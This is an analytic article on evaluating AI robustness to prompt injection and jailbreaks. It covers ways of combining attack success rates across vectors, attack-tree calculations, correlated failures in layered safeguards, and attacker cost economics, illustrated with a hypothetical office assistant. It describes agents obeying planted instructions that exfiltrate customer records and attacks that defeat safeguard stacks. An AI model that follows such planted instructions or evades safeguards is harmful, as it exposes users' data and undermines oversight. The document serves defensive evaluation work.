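| Mythos 5 | 20.0% | 28.6% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 45.4% | 55.0% | 74.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 57.5% | 50.0% | 62.8% | 56.8% | 60.7% | 62.8% | 92.1% |

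Opus 5 is ahead of Sonnet 5 on the plain average and the union, while Sonnet 5 is ahead on the highest rate and on the pooled average, in which browser scenarios have 70% of the weight. These differences are fragile, since just one more success against Opus 5 in the 14 computer-use scenarios would have raised its plain average to 18.4% and put it behind Sonnet 5. Without safeguards the two models are probably about equally robust. Both are clearly ahead of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, which come third and fourth under every rule. The budgets and attackers differed between surfaces, so the combined figures are useful for comparing models given the same tests but shouldn't be read as anyone's real chance of being attacked successfully.

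With safeguards on, none of the rules puts another model ahead of Opus 5. Attackers succeeded against it in 4 coding scenarios, 1 computer-use scenario and no browser scenarios. The corresponding figures were 5, 4 and 0 for Sonnet 5; 11, 3 and 0 for Mythos 5; and 15, 8 and 1 for Opus 4.8. When one system does at least as well as the others on every vector, it can't rank behind them under any weighted average, the highest rate or the union under independence. Buyers should check for this before debating which rule to use. Cherny's description holds for the safeguarded models when success is counted by scenario.

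Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, which had 28 scenarios at the time, ranked the models in yet another order. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. The tests were different, so the combining rule doesn't explain the change in order. The benchmark replays attacks from public competitions, whereas Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests used an automated attacker that had trained on the scenarios. The benchmark also leaves out the browser tests, in which attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 without protections in 71 of 129 scenarios. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark, and a buyer who saw only that would have had no reason to expect the browser result.

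The benchmark score is an average, and the chain of inequalities shows how widely the worst case can vary for the same average. If the 28 scenarios count equally, Opus 5's 2.0% could mean a 2% attack success rate on every scenario, or 56% on one and zero on the rest. The most robust model from another developer, Muse Spark, scored 16.5%. Opus 5's average is much lower, but the attack success rate on its worst scenario could still be higher than on Muse Spark's.

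By September the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios, and Opus 5's score had risen from 2.0% to 4.8% without any change to the model. New scenarios and attacks probably account for much of the rise, though the September tests also let a classifier pass some requests to an older model. Anthropic also split the 1.0% overall rate for Fable 5.1 (replaced by Fable 5.2 in November) by surface: 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. Computer use must have had only about a fifth to a quarter of the weight for these to average 1.0%. The 4.1% is more relevant to a company whose agent operates a computer through the screen.

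The September card contains another reversal, this time in the share of successful attempts. Gray Swan had trained a stronger attacker for the coding tests. When the models had no added safeguards against prompt injection, this attacker succeeded in 90.9% of attempts against Opus 5 and 86.9% against Fable 5. Fable 5 had higher rates than Opus 5 on the other two surfaces, 2.5% to 0.2% for computer use and 6.0% to 2.1% for the browser. Opus 5 therefore has a slightly lower unweighted average, 31.1% to 31.8%, but the higher maximum rate.

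Changing the attacker had a larger effect than changing the rule for combining success rates. With the older coding attacker, Opus 5 had a lower plain average than Fable 5.1 (1.65% versus 3.99%) and a lower maximum (2.7% versus 9.3%). With the stronger attacker, Opus 5 had a higher average (31.1% versus 19.9%) and a higher maximum (90.9% versus 56.9%). An evaluator with limited time would do better to spend it on stronger attacks than on refining the formula.

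### Four families of jailbreak

The same rules apply when testers combine methods instead of vectors. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports tests of four families of automated jailbreak against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using requests drawn from a list of 7,826 harmful ones. Two families adapt to the model's refusals, one rephrases the request once to make it more persuasive, and one disguises it with fixed templates. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed that it was. For the adaptive families, an attempt is a whole run against one request, however many prompts the run used.

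Franco gives the number of successes for each attack family but not the number of requests on which at least one family succeeded. The bounds for any success give a range for that second number.

| Rule | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Plain average of the four families | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Highest family rate | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| Requests lost to any method | 8.5% to 16.8% | 5.0% to 7.9% |

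Fable 5 has the lower rate in every family, so its average and worst-case rates are also lower. The two models' bounds on the chance of any success don't overlap, so attacks succeeded on fewer requests for Fable 5 however the methods were related. One adaptive family covered only part of the request list for each model, and less of it for Fable 5, so complete tests could have narrowed the gap.

The same tests of Opus 4.8 support a headline attack success rate of 2% or one of up to 17%. Much of the difference arises because an average lets weak attacks offset strong ones. The template attacks make up 70% of the attempts against Opus 4.8 and succeeded only 80 times in 46,956 attempts. Including them lowers the pooled average from 6.2% to 2%, even though they produced 80 more harmful answers.

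Franco later tested Fable 5.1 with two of the families, tree search (one of the adaptive ones) and persuasion. Tree search succeeded on 8.8% of requests and persuasion on 7.6%, compared with 8.5% and 3.0% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 looks much worse on the average, 8.2% against 5.8%, but the two models are nearly tied on the highest rate, with a difference of 18 requests out of 7,826. A different attacker model drove the later tests, so a gap that small is no evidence of a real difference. The share of requests on which at least one family succeeds is between 8.8% and 16.4% for Fable 5.1 and between 8.5% and 11.5% for Opus 4.8, so those ranges overlap. The ranking by average also depends on how many judges' votes count as a success. If one vote out of five were enough, Opus 4.8 would have the higher average, 10.4% against 9.9%.

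Giving more weight to some kinds of request can also reverse this ranking. On cybersecurity requests, the two families together succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1, so a buyer who worries mainly about malware would prefer Fable 5.1 despite its worse overall average.

These results also show that the highest rate depends on how finely the tester divides the data, which is a weakness. For Opus 4.8 on the same two families, the overall rate is 5.8%, while the highest rate is 8.5% by method, 10.8% by category of harm and 26.7% by subcategory. Some of the rise is real, because the model is weak on particular topics, but some may be chance, since the smallest subcategories have only 28 requests. If ten vectors all have a true rate of 2% and testers make 100 attempts on each, there is a 78% chance that at least one vector will show a rate of 4% or more. Testers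 should rerun the worst vector with new attempts before they report its rate.

### Matching the rule to the decision

A developer deciding on a release can't foresee every product or attacker, so it is hard to justify letting a low success rate on one vector offset a high rate on another. Taking the worst case across vectors for each goal fits this decision best. If the records for each goal are missing, the developer can report the highest rate as a lower bound and the sum of the rates as an upper bound.

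A company deploying a known product should calculate the chance that an attack succeeds through at least one of that product's vectors, given the number of attempts it expects attackers to make. To estimate monthly losses, the company needs the traffic-weighted success rate and the harm from each success.

Engineers testing a fix need a measure that responds to it. Suppose they cut the office assistant's web-page rate from 2% to 0.2%. The highest rate stays at 8%, while the average falls from 2.9% to 2.4% and the union from 11.2% to 9.6%. The web-page rate itself is the clearest evidence that the fix worked, and the union shows how much the fix helps against an attacker who can also use the other vectors.

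| Decision | Rule to use | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model | Worst case per goal, over all methods and vectors | The attempt budget and the list of attacks |
| Deploy it in a product | Union over the product's own vectors; traffic-weighted average for expected losses | The bounds under any dependence |
| Choose between two systems | Vector-by-vector comparison; if neither system is at least as good on every vector, a weighted average with the buyer's own weights | The highest rate for each system |
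| Check whether a fix worked | Rate on the repaired vector, before and after | The union over all vectors, before and after |

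## Using attack trees for attacks with several steps

If an attacker tries each of the office assistant's four vectors once, there is an 11.2% chance that at least one attempt makes the assistant obey a planted instruction. The company loses records only if the data then gets out, which happens in half of those cases. The chance of a loss therefore depends on both alternative attacks, only one of which has to work, and steps the attacker can't skip.

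An attack tree shows in one diagram which steps are alternatives and which must all succeed. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top and the basic steps at the ends of the branches. Its first example is opening a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or tamper with its installation. Any one of these is enough, so opening the safe is an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop on the owner, which is an AND node because the attacker must both hear the conversation and get the owner to say the combination.

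The assistant's tree has one node of each kind:

- Customer records leave the company (AND)
  - The assistant obeys a planted instruction (OR)
    - through email: 0.5%
    - through a shared document: 1%
    - through a web page: 2%
    - through the third-party connector: 8%
  - The data gets out: 50%

### Working up from the leaves

An analyst gives each basic step (a leaf of the tree) a value, then works upward, calculating each node from its children. Schneier did this with costs. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, because the attacker will choose that one, and an AND node costs the sum of its children. He mentions probability of success as another possible value but gives no rule for it. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, give rules for nodes with two children, which extend to any number:

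OR: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The listed assumptions are that steps succeed or fail independently and that the attacker tries all the chosen steps at the same time, once each.

The right pair of rules depends on what the analyst wants to know:

| Value | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest attack | Lowest child | Sum of children |
| Chance of success if the attacker tries everything | 1 − Π(1 − p) | Πp |
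| Chance of success of the likeliest single attack | Highest child | Πp |
| Lowest skill that is enough | Lowest child | Highest child |

For the assistant, the OR node again gives 11.2%, and the AND node gives 11.2% × 50% = 5.6%. The single attack most likely to succeed goes through the connector, with a success rate of 8% × 50% = 4%.

The tree is most useful for comparing fixes. Suppose the company can either halve the connector's injection rate or add an allow-list, which lets the assistant send data only to approved recipients and cuts the exit rate to 5%.

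| Change | Any injection succeeds | Data gets out | Records lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 50% | 5.6% |
| Connector rate halved to 4% | 7.3% | 50% | 3.7% |
| Connector removed | 3.5% | 50% | 1.7% |
| Allow-list | 11.2% | 5% | 0.56% |

The allow-list reduces the total more than removing the connector does, even though the connector has by far the highest success rate of the four vectors. Every attack has to pass through the exit, so a tenfold cut there reduces the total tenfold, while fixing one vector leaves the other three unchanged. On these figures, the company's best first move is to secure the exit.

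Schneier's safe has the same feature. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner raises that person's pay until a bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest attack costs only $60,000, because an attacker can use threats instead. Schneier makes a similar point about PGP, a program for encrypting email. The longer encryption keys that users worried about added little protection, because an attacker could more easily record what they typed.

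### Two drawings of the same system

Two analysts may draw different attack trees for the same system, and their answers ought to agree. In *Foundations of Attack Trees*, Mauw and Oostdijk (2005) worked out when they will. They define an attack as a collection of basic steps and the meaning of a tree as the set of attacks it contains, so trees of different shapes are equivalent if they contain the same attacks. Their example tree, for getting a free lunch, contains six attacks. Two of these are in the branch for ordering a meal and leaving without paying, either by the bathroom window or by running.

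Mauw and Oostdijk proved that a bottom-up calculation gives equivalent trees the same value if the order and grouping of a node's children don't affect the result and the AND rule distributes over the OR rule, as multiplication does over addition. The rules for finding the cheapest attack meet these conditions. For example, adding the cost of the exit to the cost of the cheapest entry gives the same total as calculating the cost of four complete attacks and picking the cheapest.

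The cost of defending a system fails the test. To stop an attack with several required steps, a defender needs to block only the cheapest step, so an AND node takes the minimum. To stop all the alternatives, the defender has to pay for each, so an OR node takes the sum. If it costs $10,000 to secure each of the assistant's four vectors and $25,000 to secure the exit, the tree above gives the smaller of $40,000 and $25,000, which is $25,000. Redrawing the tree as four complete attacks, each with its own entry followed by the exit, changes the answer to $40,000, because stopping each attack costs $10,000. The second total is too high because one $25,000 control at the exit would stop all four attacks.

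*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) points out that the chance of any success fails too. If the assistant's tree is redrawn as four complete attacks with success rates of 0.25%, 0.5%, 1% and 4%, the OR rule gives 5.7% instead of 5.6%. That gap is too small to matter, but with ten attempts on each vector, the original tree gives 34.7% and the redrawn one gives 44.2%.

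The first calculation assumes the exit is either open or closed for all attempts, like a firewall rule that an administrator did or did not set. The second assumes every successful injection gets a new 50% chance, so an attacker who fails to get the data out can try again. The company's 50% figure fits either assumption. To choose between them, the company would have to check its test logs to see whether the exit sometimes worked and sometimes failed under the same settings.

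### Steps that serve more than one purpose

An attack tree need not be a tree in the mathematical sense, because one step can feed into several branches. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) analyses an office break-in in which forging a badge is such a step. Bottom-up calculation then gives the wrong result, because each branch counts the shared step separately.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga give a minimal example in which an attacker needs two things. Step *a* or step *b* provides the first, and step *b* or step *c* provides the second. Step *b* might be taking over an administrator's account, which gives the attacker both access to the records and a way to send them out. Steps *a*, *b* and *c* cost 3, 2 and 4. Working from the bottom of the tree upward gives a minimum cost of 2 for each thing, for a total of 4. But the attacker can get both by performing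 step *b* once, so the true minimum is 2.

Their repair is to convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the basic steps. No path through the diagram asks about the same step twice, so nothing is counted twice. For this example it runs as follows:

1. Does the attacker carry out *b*? If so, the attack succeeds at a cost of 2.
2. If not, does the attacker carry out *a*? If not, the attack fails.
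3. If so, does the attacker carry out *c*? If so, the attack succeeds at a cost of 3 + 4 = 7. If not, it fails.

The cheaper of the two successful paths costs 2. The same diagram also gives the right probability. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give the three steps success chances of 10%, 5% and 60%. An attacker who tries all three succeeds through *b* 5% of the time, and through *a* and *c* with *b* failing another 95% × 10% × 60% = 5.7% of the time, for a total of 10.7%. The bottom-up rules give 14.5% × 62% = 9.0%. Their errors in cost and probability both make the system look safer than it is. When alternatives share a step, the rules overstate the probability instead, as they did when the redrawn tree treated one exit as four.

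This repair can take a lot of computation. Even finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and a decision diagram can double in size with each added step. In practice the diagrams are usually compact. Some rules need no repair. For example, a bottom-up calculation correctly finds the lowest skill level an attack requires, because using a skill twice takes no more skill than using it once. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that bottom-up calculation is correct for any pair of rules that ignores repeats in this way, provided that an attack with unnecessary steps never changes the result.

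### The cost-damage frontier

A single value for the goal leaves out harm attackers do on the way to it. Robbers who blow up a cash machine and fail to get the money have still destroyed the machine. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga therefore attach damage to the intermediate nodes as well as the goal, then look for the cost-damage frontier, which is the list of attacks for which no other attack does at least as much damage for the same cost or less.

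The paper's introductory example is an attack on a factory. A cyberattack costs the attacker 1 unit and stops production, causing $200,000 of damage. The attacker could instead force a door, which costs 2 units, and plant a bomb, which costs 3. The bomb stops production and also destroys a robot, causing $310,000 of damage in total.

| Attacker's spending | Most damage possible | Attack |
|---|---|---|
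| 0 | $0 | None |
| 1 | $200,000 | Cyberattack |
| 3 | $210,000 | Cyberattack and forced door |
| 5 | $310,000 | Forced door and bomb |

A cheapest-attack calculation would identify only the cyberattack. The frontier also shows that tripling the budget gains the attacker just $10,000, and that the next large gain requires a budget of 5 units. An owner who expects only poorly funded attackers can concentrate on the network, while one who fears better-funded attackers also has to protect the robot.

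Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga also analysed a wireless network that tracks giant pandas in a Chinese reserve. The tree has 22 basic steps, which give about four million possible attacks. Checking all of them took 34 hours, while the bottom-up method took less than a tenth of a second. If every step always worked, three cheap attacks dominated the frontier: a leak by an insider, theft of the base station and theft of its code. Once the calculation allowed steps to fail, every attack on the frontier included the insider leak. The inputs were rough, since the damage came from estimates of the pandas' economic value and the success chances from a five-point scale for detection. The change in the result is still a good reason to include success rates where testers have them. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga left computing the frontier for trees with both shared steps and uncertain success as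 an open problem.

### An attack tree for an AI agent

MATRA, the procedure that Van hamme and colleagues applied to the OpenClaw agent, uses attack trees with ratings instead of probabilities. Each tree has a harm at the top, such as the theft of customer records. The next level lists the objectives, all of which the attacker must achieve, and the level below that lists the alternative techniques and vectors for each objective.

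The assessor rates how the attacker's capability compares with the skill each vector requires, and how likely the attack is to succeed against the existing controls. A table converts these two ratings into a likelihood of low, moderate or high. Each objective then takes the likelihood of its highest-rated vector, because an attacker will prefer the easiest route. The harm takes the likelihood of its lowest-rated objective, because the attacker must achieve all of them. A second table combines the harm's likelihood with its impact to give a score from 1 to 9.

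These rules explain why the risk of stolen records stayed at 9 with a network sandbox and fell to 3 only with the later restrictions. Manipulating the agent and getting the data out were both rated high likelihood. The sandbox blocked one exit route but left others at high, so the rating for the whole objective didn't change. The later restrictions brought every exit route down to low. Low likelihood with high impact scores 3. If one route had stayed at moderate, the score would have been 6. The office assistant's allow-list needs the same check, because a 5% exit rate is realistic only if the list covers every way out.

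Van hamme and colleagues also assessed two other threats to the same database. In one, a competitor hides an instruction on a web page that leads the agent to run an enormous query, which takes the booking service down. This threat scored 9, and query limits reduced the score to 3. In the other, which needs no attacker, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but the agent ignores the word "unpaid" and cancels paid ones too. This threat scored 6, and giving the agent read-only access reduced the score to 3. The sandbox helped with neither threat. The three threats to this database needed different controls, and an assessor would be unlikely to discover that from the agent's prompt-injection rate alone.

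MATRA's term "weakest link" can mislead. Van hamme and colleagues use it for the lowest-rated objective, which is the required step that the attacker finds hardest. Elsewhere in the same paper, they use "weakest-link risk" in the usual sense, for the easiest path through the system. A reader who confuses the two might strengthen the step that is already the strongest.

They acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact, and they recommend also looking at the full set of feasible vectors. For example, if ten independent vectors each succeed 10% of the time, the highest rate is 10%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

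The rule can also overstate risk, because taking the lowest objective ignores the difficulty of the others. For the office assistant, it gives 8%, the lower of 8% and 50%, when the chance of a loss is 5.6%. It also ranks the two fixes wrongly. Halving the connector's rate would lower the result to 4%, and the allow-list would lower it to 5%, so the connector fix would look slightly better. Under the probability rules, the allow-list leaves less than a sixth as much risk as the connector fix. MATRA's three grades are too coarse to produce this exact reversal, but improving any step other than the lowest-rated one leaves MATRA's score unchanged.

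MATRA lets experts give a rating of "moderate" when they have no basis for a percentage. Its rule can be applied consistently without assuming independence, and shared steps don't distort the result, because repeating a rating doesn't change which is highest or lowest. The rule is a reasonable way to find the step that most needs attention. Where measured success rates exist, the probability rules give a better idea of how much each fix achieves.

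### When required steps are related

The AND rule multiplies probabilities, which is safe only if the steps are independent or the analyst measured them in the right way. Let *p* and *q* be the chances of two required steps. Both can't succeed more often than either one does, so the chance of both is at most the smaller of *p* and *q*. It is also equal to p + q minus the chance that at least one succeeds, and that last chance can't exceed 100%. Therefore

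max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ chance that both succeed ≤ min(p, q)

If the chance of entry is 11.2% and the chance of exit is 50%, the chance that both succeed can be anywhere from 0 to 11.2%. It is 0 if data can get out only when the injection fails, and 11.2% if data can get out every time the injection works. With the allow-list, the range is 0 to 5%, so the true figure could be about nine times the 0.56% in the table.

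The company can avoid this problem by measuring the second step only on attacks that passed the first. The chance that both succeed is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *given* the first, however the two are related. The assistant's 50% was measured this way, as the share of successful injections after which data left. The only remaining uncertainty is how the four vectors overlap, which puts the chance of a loss between 4% and 5.75%. The 5% for the allow-list must be measured the same way. Testing the list with random outgoing messages would not give the right figure, because an attacker who controls the assistant will choose recipients more carefully.

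Layered safeguards form an AND node, because an attacker has to get past all of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) traces the idea of layering to "defence in depth", a standard principle in nuclear safety that OpenAI lists among its own principles. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets through is the product of their miss rates. For example, three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss one in a thousand.

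Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 560 agent actions that safeguards should have blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of the action. The others were language models acting as judges. Whether multiplication worked depended on the pair:

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Product | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
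| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The judges tended to miss the same actions, so adding the second only halved the miss rate. Yang converts this to an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. The two judges are equivalent to ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers, while the rules and the judge together are equivalent to about 2.

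A safeguard's accuracy when used alone was a poor guide to how much it added to other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that three judges together had missed. A crude blocklist that missed 86% of the bad actions still caught a few that the judges had missed.

These results favour combining safeguards of different kinds, but they come from a fixed list of actions rather than from attackers who adapt. Developers had also tuned or patched the rules using two of the three sets of test cases, and the rules missed 53% on the third. An attacker who knows the rules could presumably evade them more often by writing actions that match none of them.

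Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact correction for two safeguards facing the same inputs:

chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If ρ is zero, only the product remains. For Yang's two judges, ρ works out at about 0.43.

One source of correlation is that some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this effect with seven safeguards around small open models. They ran the same attack twice against a model with no safeguards, and the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that. Yang similarly had trouble explaining why the judges failed together, as shared difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the link depending on the method.

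Testing safeguards one at a time can therefore misjudge how well they work together. Suppose an attacker can get the same request past two safeguards, but only with a different prompt for each. Separate tests would record two failures, although the two safeguards together might stop every prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed found the opposite error. In every comparison precise enough to tell, the attack success rate estimated from separate tests was lower than the measured rate against the assembled stack. Separate tests also gave an estimated refusal rate of 60% for harmless requests, but the stack refused 83%. A safeguard's strength also depended on the type of attack. The best safeguard cut the success rate of one type from 74% to 3%, but let through 19% of another.

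The gap can be much wider when attackers target the whole stack. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports a 71% success rate against a layered pipeline on which an earlier attack had scored 0%.

In an attack tree, it is better to enter a stack of safeguards as one step, using the success rate of attacks on the assembled system, than to enter each layer separately and multiply the rates. If testers have only the separate miss rates, the lowest one is an upper limit on the whole stack's miss rate for that set of inputs. An attacker who designs new inputs to get past the whole stack could exceed that limit.

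## Counting the attacker's costs

The third-party connector has the highest success rate of the office assistant's four vectors, but each attempt costs the attacker $2,000, enough to send 200,000 emails. An email and a connector attack each count as one attempt in the average, the highest rate and the union. A company that relies on these measures may spend its money securing a vector that few attackers can afford.

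### Cost per success

Let *c* be the cost of one attempt and *p* its chance of success. An attacker who repeats independent attempts until one works needs 1/p of them on average, so the expected cost of a success is

c / p

| Vector | Cost per attempt (c) | Success rate (p) | Cost per success (c/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | $0.01 | 0.5% | $2 |
| Shared document | $1 | 1% | $100 |
| Web page | $5 | 2% | $250 |
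| Third-party connector | $2,000 | 8% | $25,000 |

Ranking the vectors by cost per success reverses their order by success rate. The connector is the most expensive and email is the cheapest, so under Schneier's cheapest-attack rule, an attack tree would use the email figure. Only half of successful injections leak data, so on every vector a leak costs twice as much as a successful injection.

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ratio to jailbreaks that unfold over long conversations. Its defence cut the average success rate of seven such attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%. If attackers spend as much per attempt as before, each success costs them about five times as much. Doubling the cost of an attempt raises c/p as much as halving the success rate does, so making attacks slower or more laborious also helps a developer.

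The ratio applies to an attacker who moves on to a new goal after each failure. An attacker who insists on one goal may pay far more, or may never succeed, however much they spend.

Attackers also pay some costs only once, such as development time. If development costs *F* and yields *N* successes, each success costs F/N + c/p on average. Suppose $1,900 of the connector's $2,000 goes toward developing an attack that works just as well against other companies. An attacker with many targets would then pay little more than $100 per attempt, or about $1,250 per success. The company therefore needs to know how much of the $2,000 pays for work that an attacker can reuse.

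### What a budget buys

An attacker with a budget *B* can afford B/c attempts, rounded down. With that number in place of K, the formula for independent attempts gives the chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − p)^(B/c)

| Vector | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 99% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |
| Shared document | 10% | 63% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |
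| Web page | 4% | 33% | 98% | ~100% | ~100% |
| Third-party connector | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 98% |

With $1,000, an attacker has a 98% chance of success through web pages but can't afford a single attempt through the connector. Spending c/p, which is $100 for shared documents, gives a success rate of about 63% rather than 100%, because some attackers need more attempts than average.

The 98% figure also depends on all goals being equally hard. If only ten goals in fifty are achievable at all, the figure drops to 20%, and a larger budget would not raise it.

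### Detection, bans and rate limits

In theory, an attacker could send 100,000 emails for $1,000. The company receives about 2,000 hostile emails a month, so this campaign would equal about four years of its usual hostile traffic, and the company would notice. Developers of AI models also rely on detecting attackers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes detecting and banning malicious users among the safeguards that companies use.

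A simple model shows how much detection changes. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance *d* of getting the attacker blocked for good. An attempt then succeeds with probability p, ends the campaign with probability (1 − p)d, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. With unlimited money, the chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Vector | Never blocked | Blocked after 1% of failures | Blocked after 10% of failures |
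|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 100% | 33% | 5% |
| Shared document | 100% | 50% | 9% |
| Web page | 100% | 67% | 17% |
| Third-party connector | 100% | 90% | 47% |

Even a small risk of a permanent block restores the ranking by success rate, because an attack that needs two hundred tries gives the defender many more chances to notice it than one that needs twelve. For an attacker with plenty of money but few attempts, the connector is again the most vulnerable vector.

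Attackers can get around most bans by registering a new account or address. If a replacement costs *R*, the cost per success becomes (c + (1 − p)dR)/p. With a 10% chance of a block and a $10 replacement, the cost per success rises from $2 to $201 for email, to $199 for shared documents, and to $299 for web pages, while the connector stays at about $25,000. Cheap attacks are the most sensitive to bans because a replacement costs so much more than an attempt.

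A rate limit caps the number of attempts regardless of the attacker's budget. If the mail system let through only 20 messages from any one attacker, the chance of success by email would be under 10%. The limit works only if the company can tell that the messages come from the same source, so attackers spread their messages over many addresses.

Blocking can also limit the damage after an attack has worked. An essay on the *weakest link fallacy* uses payment cards as an example. Once a card number turns up in fraud, it goes on a list that every card reader stores, so a criminal can reuse the card only for a short time. The essay concludes that a well-designed system does not fail just because its weakest link does.

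### Do attackers go for the weakest link?

Economists have argued about this for two decades, partly because they have different attackers in mind. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) distinguishes three ways defenders' efforts can combine. In the weakest-link case, security depends on the smallest effort, as when a city wall is only as good as its lowest point. In the total-effort case, it depends on the sum of the efforts, as when everyone helps to thicken the same wall. In the best-shot case, it depends on the largest effort, as when there are several walls, one behind another, and only the highest matters.

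The office assistant's four vectors resemble the uneven wall, because an attacker needs to succeed through only one of them. Safeguards that all inspect the same message are more like several walls. This difference matters as systems grow. In Varian's model, adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable but a weakest-link system less reliable, since each new person may be the least careful.

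Varian's model also allows the attacker to give up. Each side compares the cost of effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker makes no effort, so a weak link may go unattacked. The defender makes just enough effort to deter the attacker.

Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, repeat the contest over many rounds. In each round the defender decides which threats to block, and the attacker uses the cheapest one left open if it is profitable. The attacker knows what every attack costs, but the defender has only estimates. Their numerical example has 25 threats, and a successful attack causes a loss of $25,000. The cheapest threat costs the attacker $15,000, and each of the others costs $1,000 more than the one before. A defender who knows these costs blocks the 11 cheapest threats. No attacks follow,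 because the cheapest remaining one costs $26,000.

Böhme and Moore find that the best strategy changes when the defender has poor estimates of attack costs. A defender who can act only once does best to block nothing, because the money would probably be spent on the wrong threats. A defender who can respond between rounds does best to block seven threats, let attackers reveal the other weak links, and fix those. Attacks then occur in about 16% of rounds. This result is based only on the defender's own losses, so it is a poor guide when customers bear the harm, as they would if the assistant leaked their records.

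Their real-world example is British payment cards. After banks required a chip and PIN, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card present rose sharply. The banks had expected shop fraud to fall but had not foreseen how fast criminals would change their methods.

An attacker who wants the office assistant to obey a single instruction would behave the same way. The cheapest route is email, at $2. If the company secures email, the cheapest route becomes shared documents, at $100. Securing those as well raises the lowest cost to $250, and then securing web pages raises it to $25,000. If the company secures the connector first, the attacker can still use email for $2.

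In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) note that most internet users appear to escape harm each year, which would not happen if attackers always found the weakest link. They argue that a criminal who attacks people en masse must make a profit on average over all of them. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth. Such an attacker faces what Varian would call total effort, because the return depends on everyone's combined defences rather than on those of the worst-protected person.

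Herley argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that an attacker who wants money must gain more per attempt, on average and counting failures, than each attempt costs. The cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into cash, as well as the attack itself. Finding victims can be the hardest part. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay, the attacker must find a visible trait that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else.

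Herley therefore separates scalable attacks, whose cost barely grows with the number of victims, from attacks that need work on each victim. Roitzsch (2010) illustrates the difference in scale in *Plight of the Targeted Attacker*, a set of slides on Herley's earlier paper of that name. One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, the same money could have paid someone on the minimum wage to spend an hour on each of 386 people. Herley advises everyone to defend against scalable attacks, but says most people can neglect many of the laborious ones.

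There is some evidence that attackers are this selective. In *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams reject the assumption that attackers are almost equally likely to exploit any known software flaw. They propose that a mass attacker decides whether a new flaw is worth the work of building an attack, and test this model on records of two million attacks.

If stolen records sell for $1 each, the connector is the only one of the office assistant's vectors that passes the profit test, even though it has the highest cost per success. An email attempt costs a cent and yields 0.0025 records on average (0.5% × 50% × 1), so it breaks even only if the attacker can sell a record for $4. The break-even price is $200 per record for shared documents and $500 for web pages. A connector attempt costs $2,000 but yields 4,000 records on average, because one success exposes 100,000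 of them, so it breaks even at $0.50. The attacker needs substantial funds, since the first success takes 25 attempts and $50,000 on average.

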